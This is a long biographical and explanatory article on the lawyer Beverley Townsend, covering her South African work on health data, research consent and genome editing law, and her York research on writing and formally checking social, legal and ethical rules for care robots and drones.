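# Beverley Townsend: from South African health law to rules for autonomous systems

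## Education, career and collaborators

Beverley Townsend, who also publishes as Bev Townsend, is a lawyer at the University of York in England. She trained in South Africa, where she first wrote about the law of health data, genome editing and medical software. At York she works with computer scientists and philosophers on how to write down the standards of conduct people expect of one another, precisely enough for a robot to follow them and an engineer to check that it does.

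The York group sorts those standards under five headings: social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC). Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, illustrate all five with the idea of dignity in adult care. The social example is a robot using the title a person prefers, such as Dr or Rabbi. The legal example is keeping sensitive personal information confidential unless the person permits disclosure. The ethical example is letting people do what they have said they want to do for themselves, such as making their own tea. The empathetic example is leaving doors open so that a person can move about freely, and the cultural one is helping with religious vestments as part of the care routine. The headings overlap, and the group draws no sharp boundaries between them. Empathy is a special case, because Townsend and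 her co-authors do not expect to build it into a machine. They use the word for the sensitivity to other people's well-being that designers and programmers need when they decide how the machine should behave.

In this work, an autonomous agent is a robot or software system that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human instruction. A normative requirement concerns how such a system ought to treat people, rather than what task it must perform. For example, a care robot in someone's home might have the task of fetching ingredients for a meal and a normative requirement to ask the person's consent before calling a human operator for extra help. The consent example comes from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), which Townsend co-wrote.

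The same paper explains why a project of this kind needs lawyers. UNESCO, the OECD and other bodies have published principles for AI, but a principle such as respect for privacy does not settle what a particular robot should do in a particular kitchen. Some relevant norms are binding law, such as the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act for a robot intended for use in the EU. Calinescu and colleagues also report poor communication between the professions, with people who lack technical training proposing requirements that engineers cannot build, and engineers overlooking the subtleties of the norms. Lawyers are also used to stating a general rule together with its exceptions.

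### Training and work in South Africa

Townsend holds a BA, an LLB (a first professional degree in law), two LLMs (master's degrees in law), a postgraduate diploma in tax, a PhD and an Oxford master's degree. The sources disagree about where she took the earliest of these. *Bev Townsend*, her University of York staff profile, lists "BA LLB LLM PGDip LLM (cum laude) (University of Cape Town)", which a reader could easily take to mean that all five are from Cape Town. African Scientists, a directory of researchers, lists the BA (1992), the LLB (1998) and the first LLM (2000) under the University of South Africa, and the diploma (2001), the second LLM (2013) and the PhD (2017) under Cape Town.

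The directory is more specific because it gives a university and a year for every degree. The York line is consistent with it if the brackets apply only to the degree just before them. An author note on the legal publisher LexisNexis's page *Dr Bev Townsend* supports this reading, since it links Cape Town only to the second LLM and the PhD.

Her first LLM covered commercial, banking and insurance law, and she worked in those industries for a long period that began either after the degree or before it. Her York page lists 12 years of corporate legal and risk work in finance, banking and insurance, and her LexisNexis page lists "over 12 years" of legal advising. Neither page names an employer or gives dates. The work would roughly fit between her tax diploma in 2001 and her second LLM in 2013, but this is an inference.

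Townsend turned to health and technology in her second LLM, which covered biotechnology law, electronic intellectual property, electronic transactions and human rights. In her dissertation, *E-Health, Social Media and the Law in South Africa* (2013), supervised by Caroline Ncube, she asked whether regulation could deal with the ethical problems of medical care and advice given online. Her PhD thesis, *Privacy and Data Protection in eHealth in Africa* (2017), supervised by Alistair Price, covered the protection of patients' data across the continent.

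In April 2019 she joined the University of KwaZulu-Natal's research group in health law and bioethics as a postdoctoral fellow, working from Cape Town. According to African Scientists, she studied the legal and ethical limits on precision genomic medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes, and how organised public deliberation could inform the regulation of disruptive technologies. Her most frequent co-author on South African law is D. W. Thaldar, who co-wrote at least 15 of the 32 publications in her York profile. They wrote about biobanks, informed consent, data protection and genome editing, often with M. Botes and B. Shozi. She also co-wrote the text on human biological material in *Lawsa*, a standard encyclopaedia of South African law.

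While she held the KwaZulu-Natal post, Townsend was also a member of a World Health Organization (WHO) working group on the regulation of AI in health and studied for a master's degree in practical ethics at the University of Oxford. The directory and LexisNexis both mention the working group without giving dates. Her York profile lists the WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) among her publications, but the WHO is the named author, so the entry does not show which parts she worked on. At Oxford she studied at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and belonged to St Catherine's College. She was still studying for the degree when she took up her first post at York, and had completed it, with distinction, by July 2024.

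### The move to York

Townsend moved to York in 2021, most probably between March and September. In March she was still publishing under a KwaZulu-Natal affiliation, though she may already have started at York, since LexisNexis lists the two posts side by side. On 20 September the American Society of International Law published her commentary on the EU's draft AI law, *Decoding the Proposed European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), with a note describing her as a Research Associate at York who worked on the law and ethics of resilient autonomous systems. The first of her research papers known to carry a York affiliation dates from April 2022. York's repository files the commentary under both Computer Science and the York Law School.

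Her work there was part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for the programme from its Strategic Priorities Fund, and one of its councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, ran it. The aim was systems that are "safe, reliable, resilient, ethical and trusted", according to *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* in National Technology News. The programme had a central hub and themed research projects called nodes. Bristol led the node on functionality, Edinburgh led governance and regulation, and York led resilience, according to UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*.

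The York node, called REASON, received £3 million, according to RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems* (2020). It brought together York, Southampton, Sheffield, Lancaster and the Open University. The project was led from computer science and also involved law, philosophy, psychology and mathematics. The University of Southampton describes the project's goal as a toolbox of methods for building highly resilient systems that comply with SLEEC norms, for uses including robotic surgery, assistive care and emergency response.

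The University of York's *Resilient autonomous systems* defines resilience as the ability to avoid or withstand disruption, recover from it, and adapt to change. A resilient system has some freedom to improvise, and its improvisation may be intrusive or unlawful. For example, a robot whose usual route to a patient is blocked might go through a room where somebody is undressing. Townsend and colleagues therefore treat SLEEC rules as constraints on resilience mechanisms that limit what an agent may do when its first plan fails. The need for such rules gave the node a practical reason to employ a lawyer.

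### The York collaborators

Radu Calinescu, a professor of computer science at York, led the node and has co-written much of Townsend's work since. The group first set out its method for deriving a robot's rules from general principles in the 2022 paper, which had eight authors, all at York. The paper's author-contribution statement describes each author's role unusually clearly.

| Author | Discipline | Contribution to the 2022 paper |
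|---|---|---|
| Beverley Townsend | Law | Concept, method, analysis and investigation, first draft |
| Colin Paterson | Computer science | Concept, method, analysis and investigation, first draft |
| T. T. Arvind | Law | Concept, method, first draft, supervision |
| Radu Calinescu | Computer science | Concept, first draft, revision, funding, supervision |
| Ibrahim Habli | Computer science (system safety) | Concept, method, revision, funding |
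| Alan Thomas | Philosophy | First draft, revision, funding, supervision |
| Ana Cavalcanti | Computer science (software for robots) | Revision, funding, supervision |

The eighth author, Gabriel Nemirovsky, worked on the method, the first draft and the revision. Only Townsend, a lawyer, and Paterson, a computer scientist, are credited with analysis and investigation. Townsend was also first and corresponding author. The credits list types of contribution but don't measure how much each person did. For example, Thomas has no credit for concept or method, yet the authors took from his earlier work their philosophical view that applying a principle always requires judgement and may change the principle itself.

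Cavalcanti's role in the 2022 paper was mainly supervisory, but her field became more important as the group moved from writing rules to checking them. She works with RoboStar, the York centre for software engineering in robotics. The group uses RoboStar's modelling language to describe a robot's behaviour precisely enough for software to test it against a set of rules. Marsha Chechik of the University of Toronto and Lina Marsso of Polytechnique Montréal joined later work on checking. Townsend has worked on medical questions with collaborators including Katie Plant, who leads REASON's work at Southampton, and Victoria Hodge, a computer scientist at York. Townsend's York profile also links her to several projects, including DAISY, a triage robot for hospital emergency departments, and ASPEN, a project on autonomous drones.

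### The BRAID fellowship and her present post

In 2024 Townsend won a fellowship from Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on the responsible use of AI. The University of Edinburgh leads BRAID in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research institute. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funded Townsend's award. The University of Edinburgh's *Alex Taylor receives BRAID fellowship* (2024) dates the announcement to 7 May. The £2.4 million scheme had 17 fellows, each with a partner outside academia, as Carter reports in *New £2.4M Initiative Pairs Researchers, Firms for Responsible AI Use*.

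Townsend partnered with Microsoft Research Cambridge on a project titled "Regulatory guidelines informing the societal and ethical factors shaping medical AI adoption". The project aimed to recommend policy guidelines on the legal, ethical and cultural aspects of adopting medical software that uses artificial intelligence. Its main published result so far is *Cautious optimism* (2025), a study of public attitudes by Townsend, Hodge and colleagues.

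Hannah Richardson of Microsoft Research is one of that study's five authors. She helped with the investigation and the handling of data, and a Microsoft employee reviewed the manuscript. The article discloses both facts, but they still matter because the study examined how regulators should treat a technology in which Microsoft has a commercial interest. The contribution statement also shows that Townsend's role had changed since 2022. It credits her with obtaining the funding and administering the project, and Arvind and Calinescu with supervision.

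No source gives the length of Townsend's fellowship. Another of the 17 fellows, Clementine Collett at Cambridge, had an award beginning in May 2024 and lasting 12 to 18 months, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy's *Research Fellow Clementine Collett awarded a 'Bridging Responsible AI Divides' (BRAID) Fellowship* (2024). If Townsend's award had the same terms, it would have ended between May and November 2025. She was still listed as a BRAID Research Fellow on her University of York profile in December 2025, but the wording was the same in July 2024 and may not have been updated since.

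Townsend was still affiliated with the University of York in March 2026, according to the most recent evidence, a paper by Calinescu and colleagues. The paper gives a York email address for her but no job title, and its acknowledgements list the resilience node and several other funders but not BRAID. York Law School's *Our people* had no visible entry for her in January 2026, but some entries there lack names, so the absence proves little. Her most recent post supported by a dated publication is the BRAID fellowship, which Townsend and colleagues acknowledged in September 2025 alongside her affiliation to the York Law School.

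## Legal analysis of health data, genome editing and AI

Most of what Townsend published before she moved to York is legal analysis, and she has continued with it since. She reads statutes, constitutions, treaties and official guidance, works out what they require of doctors, researchers and companies, and proposes changes where they conflict or leave a question open. This work can establish what conduct is lawful and where the law has no answer, but not whether researchers obey the rules, patients care about them or medical software is safe. Her legal arguments sometimes depend on such facts, and in a dispute over consent to medical research she and her co-author asked for a survey to supply them.

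### The Malabo Convention

Townsend's 2013 dissertation covered consent, confidentiality, data security and licensing in online medicine, mainly in South Africa. Her 2015 report for the mobile industry body GSMA, *mHealth Regulation Impact Assessment Africa*, examined how African countries regulate health services delivered by phone.

Electronic health services could reach people who live far from a doctor, but in her 2017 PhD thesis Townsend expected few patients to use a service they did not trust with their data. Because data cross borders, no country could protect them alone, so she looked to the African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection (the Malabo Convention), which the Union adopted in June 2014. She welcomed it as a step forward for human rights, but criticised it in detail.

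It was unclear how the Convention fitted with the data rules of regional blocs such as the Economic Community of West African States. It barred transfers of personal data to countries outside the Union without "adequate" protection but did not define adequate, and it hardly dealt with transfers between member states. Each state had to set up a data protection authority, but there was no regional authority. The Convention required consent to be express, free, specific and informed, but made no allowance for how difficult such consent is to obtain in many African settings or for ideas of privacy in indigenous African law.

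Enforcement was also weak. The Convention did not automatically take effect in national law, and it was not a model law that parliaments could copy. It needed 15 ratifications to come into force, but by June 2016 only eight of the 54 member states had signed it and none had ratified it.

Townsend suggested that the Union add a protocol or guidance notes containing a model law, or replace the data protection chapter with a separate treaty. She also suggested a code of conduct to give companies practical rules for health apps. She wanted national courts to enforce the rules wherever they could, with regional bodies stepping in only where they could not. She also wanted African rules to hold up internationally. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the "safe harbour" arrangement for sending Europeans' data to American companies, and she warned that similar African arrangements could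 fail in the same way.

Townsend wanted laws uniform enough for data to move safely between countries, but she also wanted each country to adapt them to its own conditions, because imported Western laws had often failed in Africa. She criticised the Convention for leaving states too much room to vary, yet her own plan also depended on local variation. A close reading of treaties can reveal this tension, but it can't establish how much variation is workable, or whether better privacy law would make patients more willing to use electronic services.

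The Convention took effect on 8 June 2023, after Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify it on 9 May, as Townsend (2025) reports in *Governance-by-Design as an Enabler of AI in Digital Health*, an article on sub-Saharan Africa. In 2017 she faulted the Convention for neglecting African legal traditions, but in 2025 she described its framework as consistent with African legal and cultural perspectives. Her main criticism is now that instruments of this kind move too slowly for AI. AfricLaw's *International Privacy Day 2026* (2026) describes the older regional frameworks as a significant complement to the Convention, a more favourable view of its fit with regional rules than she took in the thesis.

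### The dispute over consent to health research

In the thesis, Townsend had presented South African law as an example for other African countries. South Africa's main data statute, the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), soon worried medical researchers. Its provisions on consent took effect on 1 July 2020, with a one-year grace period before enforcement. About two weeks before that period ended, Thaldar and Townsend (2021) explained what would change and how researchers should respond in *Exempting Health Research from the Consent Provisions of POPIA*.

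The dispute is about how much a person agrees to when joining a study. Specific consent covers one project, and any other use of the person's sample or data needs fresh consent. Broad consent, given once, covers a range of future studies. Tiered consent lets the person choose among options for storage, sharing and later use. Binding Department of Health guidelines from 2015 accepted all three and favoured broad consent. POPIA, however, requires consent to be "voluntary, specific and informed".

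Thaldar and Townsend argued that POPIA does not cover a blood sample, because nobody has recorded the genetic information inside it, but applies once a laboratory analyses the DNA and stores the result. On their reading, researchers would need specific consent to collect a participant's health information, record the DNA analysis, store the data, do research on them and share them. Researchers who had built biobanks (collections of samples and data) on broad consent would have to trace the donors and ask again.

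A separate research provision in POPIA lets researchers use sensitive data, such as health information, without consent if their work serves a public interest. But it lifts only the extra restrictions on sensitive data, so the general conditions for all personal data still apply. Those conditions include six legal grounds for using data, one of which is consent. Thaldar and Townsend took consent to be the most likely ground for health research without examining the other five, so their argument is weaker for researchers who could rely on one of those.

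Staunton and colleagues had argued in *Safeguarding the Future of Genomic Research in South Africa* (2019), and again in 2020, that POPIA already allows broad consent. According to Thaldar and Townsend, this argument relied on purposive interpretation, reading a statute in light of its aims. Thaldar and Townsend objected that the Constitutional Court requires such a reading to stay faithful to the wording, and that "specific" cannot mean "broad". They also accused their opponents of considering only one of the Act's aims. Staunton and colleagues replied in the *South African Medical Journal* in 2020. Thaldar and Townsend cite the reply but do not describe its arguments, so their article is a one-sided account of the exchange.

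The two sides were closer on policy than on law, since both wanted broad consent to remain available. Thaldar and Townsend proposed asking the Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, for an exemption covering all health research. Ethics committees would still have to approve each project, and participants would still have to give specific, broad or tiered consent.

The Regulator can grant an exemption only if the public interest outweighs the interference with privacy "to a substantial degree". Research automatically counts as a public interest for this purpose, but showing that it outweighs the interference is harder. Thaldar and Townsend warned researchers not to argue from extra time and effort, because privacy is a constitutional right and inconvenience can never outweigh a right. They based the case for exemption on other rights, which might outweigh privacy. Better health supports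 people's autonomy and dignity, and the Constitution also protects scientific freedom and access to health care.

They weighed these rights against only the privacy that participants would lose by giving broad or tiered consent instead of specific consent. They thought ethical theory could not measure this loss, because asking people again may respect their autonomy or may disregard the choice of those who were happy to agree once. They therefore recommended a survey of enough South African research participants to generalise from, and an affidavit from the National Health Research Ethics Council explaining why its guidelines accepted all three kinds of consent. They conceded that the application would be hard to pursue if the survey found a significant preference for specific consent.

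The survey might support the exemption less strongly than they hoped. They wrote that the exemption would have a strong factual basis if the survey found no statistically significant preference for specific consent, but a study can fail to detect a preference that exists. Privacy is also an individual right, so even if most participants were content with broad consent, the rest would still lose a protection.

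An exemption would lift only the general conditions, so Thaldar and Townsend also proposed that the Regulator issue a code of conduct for health research. It would confirm that all health research is in the public interest. It would also let researchers send data abroad and link identifiable records with those of collaborators without prior authorisation, if a written agreement contained standard privacy clauses. They dismissed "with confidence" the objection that some research is exploitative or leads to stigma, because ethics committees must review every study. The law does require this review, but the requirement doesn't show how well the committees carry it out.

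### Genome editing

The difficulty with genome editing was that a statute might not apply to it at all. *Altering the Human Genome* (Townsend and Shozi, 2021) examined how South African law treats tools such as CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen place so that scientists can remove or insert a sequence. Changes to somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, affect only the patient, while changes to eggs, sperm or embryos (germline editing) can pass to later generations.

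South Africa had no statute written for genome editing. Section 57 of the National Health Act bans "reproductive cloning", which it defines as manipulating genetic material "to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Read literally, the ban covers editing an embryo that is meant to become a child, but a reading based on the Act's purpose limits it to cloning, since Parliament passed the Act before such editing was practicable. Townsend and Shozi supported the narrower reading with the rule that courts should interpret an ambiguous statute in the way that least restricts liberty, because a ban on editing would limit scientific freedom and parents' decisions about reproduction. They declined to say which reading was correct, though they wrote in their conclusion of "a strong argument" for the narrower one.

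This is in tension with the POPIA article, published less than three months later. In that article, Townsend and her co-author held that a statute's purpose could not displace the plain meaning of a word, whereas in the earlier one she and Shozi wrote that South African courts follow a provision's purpose even when its wording is abundantly clear. The cases differ, because the definition of cloning is muddled and the word "specific" is not. But the two articles draw on different Constitutional Court judgments, and neither explains how to reconcile them.

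The official guidance was no clearer. The Health Professions Council's 2008 guidelines called research on germline gene therapy unacceptable. The Medical Research Council's guidelines said that nobody should yet attempt to modify the germline, but another passage seemed to let doctors implant a manipulated embryo if they were reasonably certain there was no risk to the foetus. The Act itself allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old, with the health minister's permission and the donor's written consent.

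Townsend and Shozi proposed amending the Act so that its definition of cloning no longer covered other reproductive treatments. They also called for fuller definitions of terms such as "genetic testing", and for a policy written specifically for germline editing. They wanted the public to help shape that policy by learning about the science and discussing it before giving a view, because respondents to ordinary opinion polls often do not properly understand the questions. They expected this problem to be worse in South Africa because of its low literacy rates and many languages. Townsend later helped to run a public deliberation of this kind.

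They also argued that public disapproval alone could not justify a ban on genome editing, because the Constitutional Court held in *S v Makwanyane* (1995) that constitutional rights protect people from the will of the majority. The same principle seems to limit how far a survey of research participants could justify weaker consent rules under POPIA.

Townsend had already written about scientists who might ignore the rules, in *Human Genome Editing: How to Prevent Rogue Actors* (2020). The article appeared two years after reports that the first gene-edited babies had been born in China. Townsend and Shozi cite it to support the view that informed public debate can reduce the risks of the technology and calm fears about it.

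### From medical software to AI law

Townsend turned to AI in 2020 with an article in the *Journal of South African Law* on the rights of people in South Africa when health technologies use AI. The article dealt with software as a medical device, meaning software that itself serves a medical purpose. In 2021 she wrote a note on the EU's proposed AI Act. She then led *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa* (Townsend, Sihlahla and colleagues, 2023), a survey of African law.

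The survey covered 12 countries: Cameroon, The Gambia, Ghana and Nigeria in west and central Africa; Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda in the east; and Botswana, Malawi, South Africa and Zimbabwe in the south. The team chose English-speaking countries that had hosted projects of H3Africa, a genetics research consortium, and did not present them as typical of the continent. They searched government websites and legal databases and analysed 118 documents, including statutes, regulations, draft bills and official strategies. Neither the African Union nor any of the 12 countries had a law specifically on AI, although older laws applied unevenly to medical AI.

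| Area of law | Position in 2023 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | South Africa, Kenya and Uganda included software in the definition of a device | No device statute mentioned AI or algorithms, and rules on risk levels, testing and monitoring after sale were inadequate |
| Data protection | Nine countries had specific data protection rules | Cameroon, The Gambia and Malawi relied on provisions in other laws |
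| Consumer protection | Eleven countries held suppliers liable for defective goods without proof of fault; Cameroon required proof | Only South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe expressly counted software as goods, and Malawi's law excluded it |
| Intellectual property | All 12 protected computer programs by copyright and offered patents for AI inventions | Countries had yet to give guidance on who owns what an AI system generates |

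Consumer law matters here because negligence is hard to prove. A patient would have to show that the doctor should have foreseen an error that even the software's developers might have missed. Under strict liability, the patient need only show that a defective product caused the harm. Rwanda, unlike the others, also extends this liability to the regulator that approved the product. In seven of the countries, however, a buyer who uses a product to provide goods or services for sale is not a consumer, so a private clinic that bought a faulty diagnostic program might have little protection of its own.

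Townsend and colleagues recommended rules that become stricter as risk rises and that protect fundamental rights, with audits and a place for African viewpoints. They also suggested that outdated rules can hold back new technology, but legal documents alone are not enough to test this. The survey also lists shortages of money, computing power and trained staff, any of which could have the same effect.

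They pointed to the EU proposal for activities that governments should ban or restrict, citing its bans on social scoring and on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The proposal has since become law, but much of it does not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The African Union published a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it does not legally bind members.

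### Data and sovereignty

In 2023 Townsend also wrote two essays with Arthur Gwagwa, a researcher on AI and internet governance in Africa whose work she had cited in her thesis. Her University of York profile lists them as *Re-imagining Africa's sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world*, for the journal *Global Policy*, and *Authoritarian alliances and the politicking of data in Africa*, in a Stanford journal on online safety. The African survey cites the first essay on how slow African states have been to agree on rules for data.

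Townsend developed the theme of sovereignty in her 2025 article, where she argues that Africa supplies too little of the data used to train medical AI and has too little control over the data that others take. A handful of institutions, mostly in richer countries, produce most of the widely used datasets. Systems trained on them may be less accurate for African patients. She cites the WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* on the shortage of good, representative health data in poorer countries, and for the idea that data must stay complete, consistent and accurate from collection to use.

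Companies gather data from the internet without consent or payment, and weak enforcement leaves Africans exposed. Townsend compares this to colonial extraction. One of her remedies is to recognise the hospital or research institute that generates data as the data's legal owner. That could strengthen an African university's bargaining position with a foreign company, though it would not by itself give patients more control. She argues that ownership exists alongside patients' privacy rights, and that public institutions must manage health data in the public interest.

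Her other main proposal is "governance-by-design", which means building legal and ethical rules into the software that handles the data. The idea is close to her work on robots at York. Her example is India, which shows that a government can build such a system, though she acknowledges that one country's solution may not suit another.

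## Turning principles into rules and checking them by software

Governance-by-design requires someone to turn legal or ethical principles into instructions a machine can follow. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues in the York group set out a method for this, using the example of a robot that helps a person dress at home. The robot has cameras, a voice interface and a link to a remote support team. It takes health readings from the person's smart watch and can open and close the curtains.

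### From a principle to a rule

The method has five stages. In the first, people choose the principles that matter for the robot and its setting. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They add principles such as autonomy and privacy, drawn from law, professional codes, AI guidance and religious and social custom. The method does not require settling the philosophical dispute over whether a shorter list would do. For example, a utilitarian who derives all seven duties from benevolence can still accept them as a working list.

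Autonomy is too general to program, so in the second stage the group looks for a proxy, something concrete that can stand for the principle. Consent is one proxy for autonomy, and following the person's instructions is another. With advice from roboticists, the group then matches each proxy to something the robot can do. Voice recognition, for instance, lets the robot hear an instruction or a refusal. The result is a set of simple preliminary rules, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, open them".

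In the third stage, the group looks for concerns, for example that opening the curtains while someone is dressing could expose them to people outside. In the fourth, it looks for conflicts between principles, here autonomy and privacy, and tries to resolve them with defeaters, the "unless" clauses that state when a rule is overridden. In the fifth, it labels the rule as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural, records which principles the rule promotes and which it undermines, and tests the rule again for new concerns. If it finds any, it returns to the third stage.

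The preliminary curtain rule favours autonomy but puts privacy at risk. Townsend and colleagues therefore add a privacy clause: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This protects privacy and helps the user understand the robot, but it reduces autonomy and can harm psychological health, because a refusal may upset the user. When they test the rule again, they identify this new harm and add a distress clause: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all. This improves autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy. Later clauses override earlier ones, which gives four possible outcomes.

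| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | Response to "open the curtains" | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Opens them | Preliminary rule |
| Yes | No | Keeps them closed and explains why | Privacy clause |
| Yes | Yes | Opens them | Distress clause |
| No | Yes | Opens them | Distress clause, with the same result as the preliminary rule |

A rule like this cannot capture everything that privacy means. Townsend and colleagues want rules only to express some key features of a principle in one setting. They also do not expect any list of exceptions to be complete. For example, if it is night and the lights are off, the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone, so the rule would need another clause. They advise stopping when another round would add no confidence. This is practical, but a team can feel confident and still have missed an important exception.

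The principles are also not ranked, so the list does not show whether privacy outweighs autonomy. Townsend and colleagues answer that each principle's importance depends on the setting and that stakeholders should judge it case by case, rating each effect as high, moderate or low in severity. They rated the harm from distress as high, so preventing it took priority over privacy. Another group might have told the robot to offer a dressing gown first, or to call a human carer. The method would help both groups explain their choices, but it could not show which choice was better.

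Stakeholders may never agree, but Townsend and colleagues argue that discussion still makes the result more legitimate because it separates what people accept from what they dispute. For disputes that nobody can resolve, they recommend agreeing on a policy for how to proceed, but they don't say what it should be. In 2026, Calinescu and colleagues went further, writing that developers may have to cancel the robot if stakeholders cannot settle the requirements. They consider this a good outcome.

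The curtain rule has a practical weakness too, because it works only if the robot correctly infers distress from speech and facial expressions. If the robot missed real distress, it would keep refusing even though the refusal was harming the user. If it mistook irritation for high distress, it would expose an undressed person to the street. Better wording cannot prevent either error. Townsend and colleagues do include a rule requiring the robot to tell the user when it is using emotion recognition, a duty they link to the draft EU AI Act.

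They describe their aim as a "proof of concept" that sets aside many questions of feasibility. They explain what stakeholders would contribute but do not report recruiting any or running a trial with users. The example shows that the method can produce a usable rule on paper, but not whether people would feel better treated by a robot that followed it.

### Refused medication

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) considers a care robot that gives people their medicines. If a person refuses a dose, respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, and preventing harm is a reason to do something about it. The team used stakeholder input to map the choice on a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a situation and acting on it. They then wrote the choice as rules with defeaters.

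The main new element is urgency. The robot may need to respond differently when the medication is critical, so the same two principles can lead to different actions. However, under English law an adult with mental capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment, so a lawful robot could remind the person, ask again or alert a carer, but could not force them to take the medication.

### How software finds a clash

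The 2022 rules were English sentences, which are too imprecise to check formally. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a small language for them. Each rule has a "when" part and a "then" part, and may have a deadline and "unless" clauses. The language separates events, such as an alarm sounding, from measures, such as the temperature, which the robot can read whenever it needs to. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped develop the wording, and preferred it to the "if-then-else" style of ordinary programming because rules with several exceptions were easier to read.

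Two rules for a firefighting drone show how a clash arises:

- Alarm rule: `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`
- Battery rule: `when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minutes`

The alarm rule keeps a noisy drone away from the operators at its base. The battery rule sends the drone back when its battery is low and no fire seems to be near. Each rule is reasonable alone, but the two might conflict. To check, the software translates both into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that run side by side, in which a special event marks each passing second. A program called a model checker then explores the sequences of events that both rules allow. The rules do not conflict if something other than the passage of time can still happen after every such sequence.

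These two rules fail the test. Suppose the battery runs low at 20 degrees and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the battery rule requires the drone to go home at once, and the alarm rule forbids it.

The software also checks for redundant rules, which forbid only what another rule already forbids. For example, one drone rule requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and a second requires the same alarm within two seconds. Any drone that obeys the second rule also obeys the first, so the team can delete the first. Engineers can describe the robot's design in the same notation and check whether it obeys each rule.

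This approach compares rules two at a time. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) instead translates the whole set into logic and tests what the rules allow in combination. The tool it presents can also detect whether a set permits a known harm or is so strict that the robot cannot do its job.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example of an overly strict rule. A care robot that finds someone on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would treat their silence as a refusal and leave them on the floor without calling. The corrected rule limits the exception to responsive people, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anyone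 answers.

The same rule clashes with one that requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds soon after a conscious person has refused help, the rules both require and forbid the call. (The ban lasts four minutes in the paper's table and three in its text, but the clash occurs with either.) Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. That removes the clash, but it also shortens how long the robot must respect a refusal, even when there is no smoke. An exception for smoke alarms alone would protect autonomy better. Such a repair is an ethical choice as well as a technical one, so stakeholders need to approve it.

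### The evaluations and Townsend's part in them

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the language and the pairwise checks with five experts from fields including ethics, law, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote rules for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, and the researchers added some of their own.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 13 | 14 |
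| Researchers' rules | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies | 22 | 6 |
| Rules remaining after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules tested against the robot's design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules that the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts accepted all the reported conflicts and redundancies as real, but some had little to do with ethics. The dressing-robot conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability. Few rules reached the design test because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine abilities that the robots did not yet have.

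The curtain rule was among those tested. In its coded form, the robot has 60 seconds to open the curtains, or 30 seconds to refuse if the user is underdressed. The software check showed that the design obeyed the rule. In the article's description of the design, however, the robot refuses a highly distressed user. The rule requires the opposite, so the description is probably a mistake. The rule was labelled ethical and social in 2022 but cultural and empathetic in 2025. This does not affect the check, but it suggests that the labels depend heavily on who assigns them.

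A rule can pass the checks and still not mean what its writers intended. Another dressing-robot rule requires the robot to call for support within a minute of a fall, "unless" the user does not assent, "unless" there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues say this makes assent unnecessary in an emergency. But in their language, a final "unless" clause with no response attached cancels the whole rule, so the rule as printed does not require the robot to call anyone in an emergency. The checks could not detect this because they only compare rules with one another and with the design.

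The design failed a rule about abandoned dressing, which gives the user two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. An engineer had separately required the robot to complete any support call within one minute of a fall. When the user fell and dressing then stopped, the robot could not meet both requirements. A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict. That judgment is open to question, because a longer limit could mean a longer wait for someone who has fallen.

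The checks were fast enough to run before a robot goes into use. With the original deadlines, the conflict and redundancy checks together took at most 2,300 seconds (about 38 minutes), even on all 21 dressing-robot rules. But longer deadlines greatly increase the number of situations the software must explore. When the researchers made the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours.

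The experts found the language intuitive, but they could not use it to forbid an action permanently or require two actions in one response. They also had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with exact times. Having to be exact may be useful discipline for lawyers, whose rules often rely on words such as "reasonable" or "prompt". It also means that somebody must choose a number that the law leaves open.

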